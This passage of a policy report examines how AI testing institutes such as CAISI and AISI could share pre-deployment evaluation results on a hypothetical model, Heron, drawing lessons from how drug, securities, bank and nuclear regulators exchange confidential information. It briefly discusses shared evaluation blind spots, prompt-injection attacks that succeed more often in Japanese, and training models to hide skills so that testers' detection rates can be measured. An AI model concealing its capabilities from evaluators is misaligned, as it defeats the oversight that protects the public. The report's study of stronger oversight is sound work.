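A third institute with the same blind spot adds about one percentage point, so ten members running the same public tasks would be little safer than two. A cruder test adds more than a good copy of the first test if it has different faults. A careful review of transcripts could help as much as repeating the evaluation with similar methods, and it needs no access to the model. This assumes the review would uncover half the misses, which is generous if CAISI never tried the right attack.

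British officials would also want to know how likely a model is to be dangerous after it has passed. If 30% of models like Heron have the ability and the tests never raise a false alarm, the chance that Heron has it is still about 8% after a clean result from CAISI alone. It falls to about 4.5% after two clean tests with a shared blind spot, and to under 2% after two independent ones. An 8% chance may be tolerable for a model that helps with credit card fraud but far too high for one that helps with a biological weapon.

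The Network may be giving its members the same blind spots while making their results easier to compare. In the third exercise, participants ran Cybench with software and agents that CAISI had written, although the United States did not take part. Shared tools remove accidental differences like the one in the maths test, but any fault in them can affect every user's results. Institutes could use shared tasks to check one another's software, and separate, private tasks to look for dangers.

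### Why a government might rely on a partner

Good tests take a lot of work. AISI and its contractor spent five months on a single simulated network. For the agent exercise, the institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 software tools into eight languages, and native speakers marked the results. According to the Network's guidance, some testers will have to leave steps out, and which steps to prioritize is an open question. Kenya's institute would probably learn more from a week of reading American transcripts than from running a small, hurried copy of the American test.

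Developers would benefit because they would issue fewer logins to reduced-safeguard versions of their models. Relying on another government's evaluation would also save time before a launch, especially for a partner that would otherwise have to wait for the American review before starting its own test.

A government can rely on a partner for some subjects and not others. AISI could accept an American finding on warhead design that it cannot check, review the transcripts of CAISI's hacking tests, and run its own biology tests. Drug regulators already divide work with foreign partners in a similar way.

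### Where a borrowed result misleads

A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the Network's second exercise, in which the Japanese team measured attacks that try to make a model disregard its instructions. Against one model, the attacks worked 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Japanese officials who had relied on an English-language test of that model would have underestimated the attacks' success rate by more than half. Overall, though, the models' answers in other languages were acceptable almost as often as in English.

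Even a good result in another language may not last. In the third exercise, one model seemed harder to hijack with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team attributed this to incompetence, because the agents often failed to use the Farsi tools, and expected the agents to become less safe as they became more capable.

Countries also face different threats. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, some of which mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service that much of the country uses. The Hindi translators replaced M-Pesa with an Indian equivalent. An American fraud test would probably include neither service.

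Thresholds differ too, because they depend on law and judgement. One question in the language exercise assumed that T.S. Eliot's poems were under copyright, but in Canada they were not. A French marker and an English marker read nearly the same answer about defeating copyright protection, and only the French marker found it detailed enough to be harmful. In such cases an institute can use its partner's transcripts but has to mark them itself. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also requires evaluations to show that their results are sound, hold outside the test and can be reproduced, and a one-page American summary could not show any of these.

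Automated marking can make it even riskier to accept a pass. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, human markers found 81 unacceptable, and the automated judge caught only 41 of them. It rejected none of the answers that the human markers accepted, so for that model and judge only a fail was reliable. In the later exercise, however, both automated judges were stricter than human markers in Mandarin.

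Political pressure on the tester could also make an evaluation less reliable. NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, alongside rigorous measurement. The White House has since reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Officials might play down a danger in a product they want to export, or exaggerate one in the product of a company they are fighting. AISI is part of the British government and needs developers' goodwill, so its partners could have similar doubts about its reports. There is no public evidence that either institute has changed a score for political reasons. Transcripts protect against exaggeration better than against omission, because a partner can use them to check a reported danger but cannot check a test it was never told about.

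### Measuring the overlap

The two assumptions that matter most, how often institutes miss a danger and how often they miss the same one, can both be measured. A developer could train copies of an old model to reveal particular skills only when testers elicit them in the right way. CAISI and AISI would then look for the skills without knowing what they were. If each institute missed 20% of a hundred hidden skills, both would miss about four of the same skills if their mistakes were independent, and about eleven if half were shared. Twenty skills would be too few to distinguish these cases, since the expected number of joint misses would be about one or about two. The result would be a rough guide, because deliberately hidden skills may be easier or harder to find than skills nobody has noticed.

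A second trial could compare accepting a partner's conclusion, reviewing its evidence and repeating its test. Before both institutes next test the same model, each would write down its tasks, budgets and number of attempts. Participants in the 2024 pilot discussed this practice, called preregistration. AISI would record what it would advise ministers after reading CAISI's headline finding, again after reading the transcripts, and again after finishing its own test. CAISI would do the same with AISI's results. If the transcripts seldom changed the advice, headline findings would be enough for most purposes. If AISI's own test often changed it, the trial would show what Britain loses when it has to wait for access to a model.

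## What drug, financial and nuclear regulators' exchanges show

CAISI and AISI have little experience exchanging confidential results, but officials in other fields routinely share confidential information. Drug regulators send each other companies' trade secrets, securities regulators share customers' bank records, and nuclear inspectors examine plant designs that owners keep from competitors. All of them had to agree in advance on who may receive what, and most have had a leak or a refusal that tested those rules.

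### Drugs: a written promise before any document

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the best-documented system for sharing confidential information. A company that wants to sell a drug must give the FDA its trial data and a description of how it makes the drug. The FDA may share much of this with foreign regulators, under rules that depend on the kind of secret.

A federal regulation, which FindLaw reprints, governs how the FDA shares unpublished trial results and similar commercial information with foreign regulators. The foreign agency must show in writing that it has the legal authority to keep the information secret, and must promise not to release it unless the company agrees or the FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential. An FDA official must also establish either that the company has consented in writing or that sharing would serve public health. The FDA can therefore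 send a foreign regulator a company's unpublished safety data without asking the company. It needs the company's consent to send such information to an international organisation, according to FDA's *Information Disclosure to Foreign Governments*.

Manufacturing secrets have stronger protection. The regulation allows the FDA to share them only with the company's written permission, or with a foreign scientist who reads them on the FDA's premises during a joint review. Congress added another route in 2012. Under the U.S. Code, only the head of the FDA may certify that a government has the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets. Once the two sides have a written agreement, the FDA can share trade secrets from a factory inspection if the other government could have obtained them itself and will use them only for civil regulation. It can share other trade secrets to warn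 a government or help an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to think that a drug may well cause serious harm or death.

The FDA has certified the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Commission's health department and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA. It signed a matching promise to the two EU bodies in 2017, five years after Congress passed the law. The FDA agreed to tell them about any court or legislative demand for their information, to try to keep the information from the public even if it had to comply, and to warn them if American law changed. The promise creates no legal rights or obligations, and according to FDA's *International Arrangements*, such a commitment never requires either side to share anything.

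Both sides keep shared documents confidential mainly because they want to go on receiving them. FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023) sets out the procedure FDA staff follow after a leak. A foreign agency must report any suspected leak of FDA material within a day of discovering it. The FDA can stop sharing at once and may propose ending the arrangement. If the leak involved a company's secrets, the foreign agency tells the company, without identifying the employee responsible or the recipient. FDA employees who leak can face criminal charges, and the company can sue for damages.

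Under the procedure, it is also a leak if a foreign agency shows the material to another part of its own government that has not signed a commitment. If CAISI copied this rule, AISI could not show a report on Heron to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre until the centre had signed one too.

The 2012 law also lets the FDA refuse a freedom of information request for drug information that a foreign government supplied in confidence under a written agreement, if the information concerns an inspection, an investigation or a dangerous drug. The protection lasts 36 months unless the agreement sets a different period. Congress and the courts can still see the material. CAISI has no such protection for what it receives, including AISI's private hacking questions.

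In December 2020 the EMA, the EU's drug regulator, announced that hackers had broken into its systems and accessed documents on the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine. Some of the documents appeared online the following month, and the EMA said the hackers had altered some of them in ways that could damage trust in vaccines. Testing institutes could face the same problem, because a doctored transcript of Heron would be hard to refute without publishing the real one. The EU and the United States continued to cooperate after the hack, including through their agreement on factory inspections.

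### Accepting each other's factory inspections

In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories rather than both inspecting the same ones, but they never fully implemented the agreement, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). When they tried again in 2017, the EU checked that the FDA inspected to an equivalent standard, and the FDA assessed each EU country's inspectorate separately. The FDA had accepted seven of the 27 countries now in the EU when the new agreement took effect in November 2017, and it took another 20 months to accept the other 20. The two sides then repeated the assessments for veterinary medicines, which took the FDA three more years.

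The FDA said it cut routine inspections in the EU by 25% in 2019 by relying on its partners' reports under the agreement, according to GMP Compliance's *MRA*, an article on a trade site. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to postpone inspecting a factory in a third country if the FDA has already inspected it, though they decide case by case.

Neither side gave up the right to inspect, and GMP Compliance's *Despite MRA* asks why the FDA still visits European plants so often. The agreement also excludes some of the hardest products, including experimental medicines and gene and cell therapies, and a decision on human vaccines is still pending. Governments have thus relied on each other most readily for established products made by familiar methods. An unreleased AI model is closer to an experimental medicine, so this precedent gives little reason to expect governments to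 quickly recognize each other's tests of one.

### Reviewing cancer drugs together

Project Orbis comes closer to joint testing. Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, had noticed that companies applied to sell their most important cancer drugs in the United States first, while smaller countries waited months or years for an application and sometimes never got one. In *Reflections on 25 Years of Global Oncology*, Pazdur (2025) explained that in response, the FDA began in 2019 to ask companies to apply to several regulators at nearly the same time, and to invite those regulators to its internal review meetings. He stressed that the FDA still did its entire review itself.

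FDA's *Project Orbis* lists eight partner countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The company signs a separate letter for each agency, authorising it to share "any data or information" about the application. The agencies also need confidentiality commitments with one another. MHRA's *Project Orbis* states that each country remains "fully independent" in its final decision.

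By July 2025 the project had handled 633 applications for 79 products, according to Pazdur. IntuitionLabs' *Project Orbis* (2026), an article by a software vendor that summarises published research, reports that 81 of the FDA's 244 cancer approvals between May 2019 and November 2023 went through the project. In a Swiss study it cites, companies applied in Switzerland a median of 33 days after applying to the FDA for Orbis drugs, against 168 days for other cancer drugs. The project selects drugs that promise a large benefit, and companies might have applied quickly for those anyway, so Orbis probably explains only part of the difference. The median wait between American and Canadian approval of Orbis drugs rose from 49 days in 2020 to 235 days in 2023.

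The Swiss study also suggests that regulators can discuss applications together and still make independent decisions. Swiss and American regulators reached the same decision on 81% of the Orbis applications and 76% of the others, a small difference. Shared tools can lead AI institutes to miss the same problems, but joint discussion alone need not stop them from reaching independent judgments.

Drug companies wanted China to join Project Orbis, but Pink Sheet's *Project Orbis Nears 30 Approvals In Oncology* reported that the plan might be on indefinite hold because of tensions between the US and Chinese governments, and suggested that confidentiality was one of the difficulties. Pazdur warned that even with friendly countries, arranging commitments between eight agencies and a newcomer would take time, and he named staff numbers as a constraint.

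### Securities regulators: entry by examination

The largest information exchange is run through the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate stock markets. An official in Paris who suspects insider trading may need to know who owns an account in Singapore. Under IOSCO's 2002 multilateral memorandum, the Singaporean regulator obtains the bank and brokerage records, identifies the owner and tells the official.

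The memorandum is not binding, so each regulator needs powers under its own country's law. American law lets the Securities and Exchange Commission use its investigative powers for a foreign regulator even if nobody has broken an American rule, and British law gives the Financial Conduct Authority a similar power. The recipient may use the information to enforce securities law and must otherwise keep it confidential. A regulator can refuse a request if complying would break its own country's law or harm the public interest, or if prosecutors at home have already begun a case on the same facts.

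Applicants have to prove that their law allows all this, and a panel of other regulators checks their proof. By about 2010 IOSCO had accepted 67 applicants and told 43 others to remove legal obstacles first, according to Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross-border market misconduct*. IOSCO did not accept bank secrecy laws as an excuse. A-Team Insight reported that two applicants passed in the same round after closing gaps in their powers that earlier assessments had found.

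IOSCO also put pressure on members that did not sign its memorandum. CMS's *IOSCO* (2013), a law firm's note, describes a resolution to gradually reduce their influence over key decisions. The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year and 129 at its twentieth anniversary, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*, and IOSCO's work programme for 2026 lists 131. The anniversary announcement also mentions more than 5,500 requests for information, almost certainly one year's total, since IOSCO counted 56 requests in 2003 and more than 3,000 in 2015.

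The examination tests an applicant's laws, not whether its government is on good terms with the others. SFC's *Investigatory assistance and exchange of information*, a list kept by Hong Kong's securities regulator, shows that Iran's regulator has signed the agreement and that Syria's met the requirements in 2010. Governments that distrust each other can accept this because one suspect's trading records seldom matter to national security. They would be far less willing to share test results on AI models' hacking abilities with anyone who passed a legal test.

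Signing a memorandum also does not guarantee that a regulator will share information. China's securities regulator signed in 2007, but for years American officials could not get the papers behind the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. The Chinese affiliates of the big accounting firms argued that Chinese secrecy law forbade them to hand the papers over, and four of them paid $500,000 each in 2015 to settle the American case. The memorandum did not get American inspectors full access. They got it only in 2022, because Congress had threatened two years earlier to remove the companies from American stock exchanges.

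In 2017, IOSCO approved an enhanced memorandum for regulators with more powers. IOSCO's *Text of the EMMoU* cites new technology, more closely connected markets and the lessons of the financial crisis as reasons. Signatories must be able to obtain audit papers, compel witnesses to attend, help to freeze assets, and get internet and telephone records, according to SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU*. The older memorandum stays in force for other signatories. Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance* reports that Malaysia, Spain and Kenya joined the 27 existing signatories in May 2025. Most proposals for sharing AI results would put Kenya in the outer circle, but it qualified for IOSCO's enhanced memorandum because the entry requirements were public and it met them.

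### Bank supervisors: a small room and a larger one

Large international banks have supervisors in several countries, so the home country's supervisor runs a "college" of supervisors for each bank. Members exchange their assessments of the bank's risks and management, which are among the most sensitive documents a supervisor holds. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published principles for colleges in 2010, after the financial crisis. Each of the roughly 30 banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system has a college, as do many smaller international banks.

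American law lets bank supervisors share confidential information with foreign counterparts if this does not harm American interests, and requires them to obtain a promise of confidentiality where necessary. The EU goes further by assessing whether a non-EU supervisor's secrecy rules are equivalent to its own before that supervisor can join an EU supervisory college.

The home supervisor often divides a college of bank supervisors into a core group, which receives the most information, and a wider group. A country can depend heavily on a bank but not qualify for the core group because the bank's local branch is too small. The Network would face the same problem, since a model's risk to Kenya depends little on how important Kenya is to the developer.

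Sharing information also does not guarantee that supervisors will act together. Belgian and Dutch supervisors had exchanged information about the bank Fortis for years, but when it began to fail in September 2008, they disagreed about its condition and how urgently they needed to act. Their governments agreed on a joint rescue but abandoned it within a week, and the Dutch state bought the Dutch parts of the bank. AISI and CAISI might likewise read the same transcripts and disagree about whether Heron should be released.

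### Reactor designs

A company that wants to build the same reactor in several countries must satisfy a regulator in each. In 2006 regulators started the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme to compare their reviews. They set up a working group for each design, open to members whose countries were reviewing it. The programme began with ten regulators and later had about fifteen. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an arm of the OECD, provided its staff.

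Nuclear regulators had no general power to share a reactor designer's secrets. They exchanged proprietary documents under bilateral arrangements, usually with the designer's consent, and a regulator often had the same documents already because the designer had also applied to it for a licence. The regulators published common positions on technical questions, but each issued its own licence.

Cooperation between nuclear regulators could produce a warning before a product was finished. In November 2009 the British, Finnish and French regulators jointly announced that the control and safety systems of the EPR, a French reactor design, were not independent enough of each other, and that the makers would have to change them. Each regulator had reached this concern in its own review. A developer would find such a joint statement much harder to dismiss than one regulator's complaint.

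The American and Canadian nuclear regulators agreed in 2019 to work together on small and advanced reactors, and Britain's joined them in 2024. They have published joint reports on parts of the BWRX-300, a small reactor that Ontario is building. Canada lets a designer pay for a review before anyone has applied to build the reactor. This is the precedent most like pre-deployment testing of AI models, because a private company volunteers an unfinished design to officials and lets them discuss it with colleagues abroad. However, the designer does so because it will need a licence later, whereas Calder needs no licence to sell Heron in Britain or the United States.

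Politics also interrupted technical work among nuclear regulators. In May 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Nuclear Energy Agency suspended Russia's membership, when regulators in several other countries were still overseeing Russian-designed reactors.

### What nuclear inspectors may take away

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has safeguards agreements with about 190 countries and carries out roughly 3,000 inspections and other checks a year. Unlike the other bodies in this comparison, it collects confidential information from governments but is not meant to pass it on to other governments. Its standard agreement requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets and forbids it to give any state the information it obtains, except for specific facts its governing board needs.

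If a government considers a plant's design especially sensitive, it can insist that IAEA inspectors study the documents on its own premises. The IAEA then keeps no copy, but the government must keep the documents available for further inspection. Governments can also reject individual inspectors. In September 2023, Iran barred several experienced inspectors, and the IAEA protested that this harmed its work.

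The IAEA can dismiss an employee who leaks, but a national court can usually prosecute the person only if the agency waives immunity. The worst leaks happen after inspectors report their findings. Confidential reports on Iran go to all 35 governments on the agency's board, and journalists often get them the same day. Iran has repeatedly accused the agency of failing to protect its information. Far fewer people read the detailed inspection records, and those appear in the press much less often, which supports the argument for giving summaries of AI tests to many governments and transcripts to only a few.

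The countries with the most sensitive nuclear material have the lightest inspection obligations. The five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States, choose which of their facilities to open to inspection. A similar inspection agency for AI would be of little use if the countries with the leading developers had the same choice.

### How AI institutes compare

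The table sets these bodies beside the AI institutes. "Recipient" means the government or agency that gets the information.

| Who shares | Legal power to obtain information | Legal power to share it abroad | Check on the recipient's secrecy law | Penalties for leaking | Stable test methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug regulators (FDA) | Yes: a drug needs approval | Yes, with or without the company's consent, depending on the secret | Written statement, plus certification for trade secrets | Criminal charges and damages for FDA staff; recipients' staff under their own law | Yes, including written factory standards |
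| Securities regulators | Yes | Yes, under national laws | Examination by a panel of regulators | National law; up to two years in prison in Britain | Rarely an issue: they mostly share records |
| Bank supervisors | Yes | Yes, under national laws | Formal assessment in the EU, promises elsewhere | National law, often criminal | Common capital rules, but much judgement |
| Reactor regulators | Yes: a plant needs a licence | Limited, usually with the designer's consent | Bilateral arrangements | National law | Mostly, though engineering codes differ |
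| IAEA | Yes, by agreement with each country | Very little: mainly to its board | Not applicable | Dismissal; prosecution if it waives immunity | Yes |
| CAISI and AISI | No | No specific power: they rely on consent and general law | None published | American criminal law for CAISI staff; mainly civil claims for AISI's | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, once a confidentiality arrangement exists | Required by the AI Act | EU staff rules and national law | No |

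The AI Office looks much more like the established regulators than CAISI and AISI do, because it has legal authority and they don't. But those two institutes do most of the testing, and the AI Office doesn't have much experience of it.

### Do these models transfer?

One argument for applying these precedents to AI is that the governments are largely the same. Six of the Network's ten members, including the United States, have regulators in Project Orbis, and the EMA is an observer. Securities regulators from all nine national members have signed the IOSCO memorandum. American officials have already reviewed British and EU secrecy protections and found them good enough for manufacturing secrets, which can be worth as much to a rival as Calder's description of its filters. Officials in these countries therefore know how to keep a foreign company's secrets, though they work at different agencies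 from those that test AI models.

Drug companies have also consented to sharing hundreds of times. They signed letters for Project Orbis because it might get their drugs approved sooner in several countries. AI developers have had little comparable reward for agreeing to onward sharing. They might be more willing if, for instance, Canada's institute promised not to ask for its own login to Heron once it had received CAISI's full report.

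The first of four serious objections concerns compulsion. A drug company that dislikes the FDA's sharing still needs FDA approval to sell in America, whereas Calder can stop sending models to CAISI. This is a strong objection to sharing without the company's consent, but a weak one if the company agrees.

A foreign drug or reactor regulator also tends to have its own file, because it receives the application or could demand it. The exchange adds another regulator's opinion. Congress followed this principle in the law on factory inspections, limiting that kind of sharing to governments that could obtain the information themselves. Most of the Network's members could not demand anything from Calder, so CAISI's report would be the only information they had. That makes the report more valuable to them, and sharing it harder for Calder to accept.

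Another difference is reciprocity. Singapore answers the French regulator's request because it will need France's help one day. With AI models, the United States would do most of the sharing, and a mostly one-way exchange depends on politics, as Britain learned in September.

Finally, a stolen drug file hurts the company but only rarely gives the thief a means to hurt the public, whereas a transcript in which Heron explains how to attack a hospital network can hurt the company and give the thief such a means. Drug regulators work to settled standards, yet the FDA still needed 20 months to finish checking 27 countries. An AI institute starting such a check today would have little to check against beyond the Network's guide to automated tests.

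These objections are much stronger against copying mutual recognition, which needs agreed methods and years of inspection, than against copying confidentiality agreements, which work the same way whatever the documents contain. Transcripts about weapons and hacking would still need stricter handling than a drug file.

### What they could copy without new law

CAISI and AISI could exchange confidentiality promises like the one the FDA gave the EU, which is about a page long and creates no legal obligations. Each institute would list the laws that let it protect the other's information, and promise to report a court demand, a change in its law or a leak within a day. They could also name the offices in each government that may read the material. The institutes could publish their promises, as the FDA does.

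Developers could sign letters modelled on those used in Project Orbis. Calder would sign one for AISI and another for Canada's institute, so it could refuse one country without blocking the other. Each letter would name the model, the purpose and the officials who may see the results. The letters would also give CAISI's officials a clear defence under the Trade Secrets Act.

The Network could adopt IOSCO's entrance examination. Members would describe their secrecy and disclosure laws, three or four other members would check the answers, and the Network would publish the results. A country that failed would learn which law to change, as the 43 regulators on IOSCO's waiting list did. Small institutes could not carry out a review as thorough as the FDA's, so they might begin with one kind of information, such as test results on models already on sale.

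Regulators in the FDA's cancer discussions speak every month about applications under review, and Pazdur wrote that the aim was to understand their differences, not to reach consensus. CAISI and AISI could also hold similar monthly calls about each model they are both testing, if the developer agreed. For their most sensitive documents, they could use the IAEA's method. A British official would read the transcripts at CAISI for a day and leave without a copy, and CAISI would keep them available for further questions.

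Other features need legislation. A letter signed by the two institutes could not give either of them the FDA's power to share a company's secrets without consent, or its protection for foreign documents in freedom of information cases. Congress gave the FDA both in 2012, in a few paragraphs of a longer law on medicines. If CAISI had good reason to expect serious harm, a similar clause could let it send London the secrets needed to understand a danger in Heron, even if Calder objected. The clause could also let CAISI withhold AISI's questions from an American journalist for three years.
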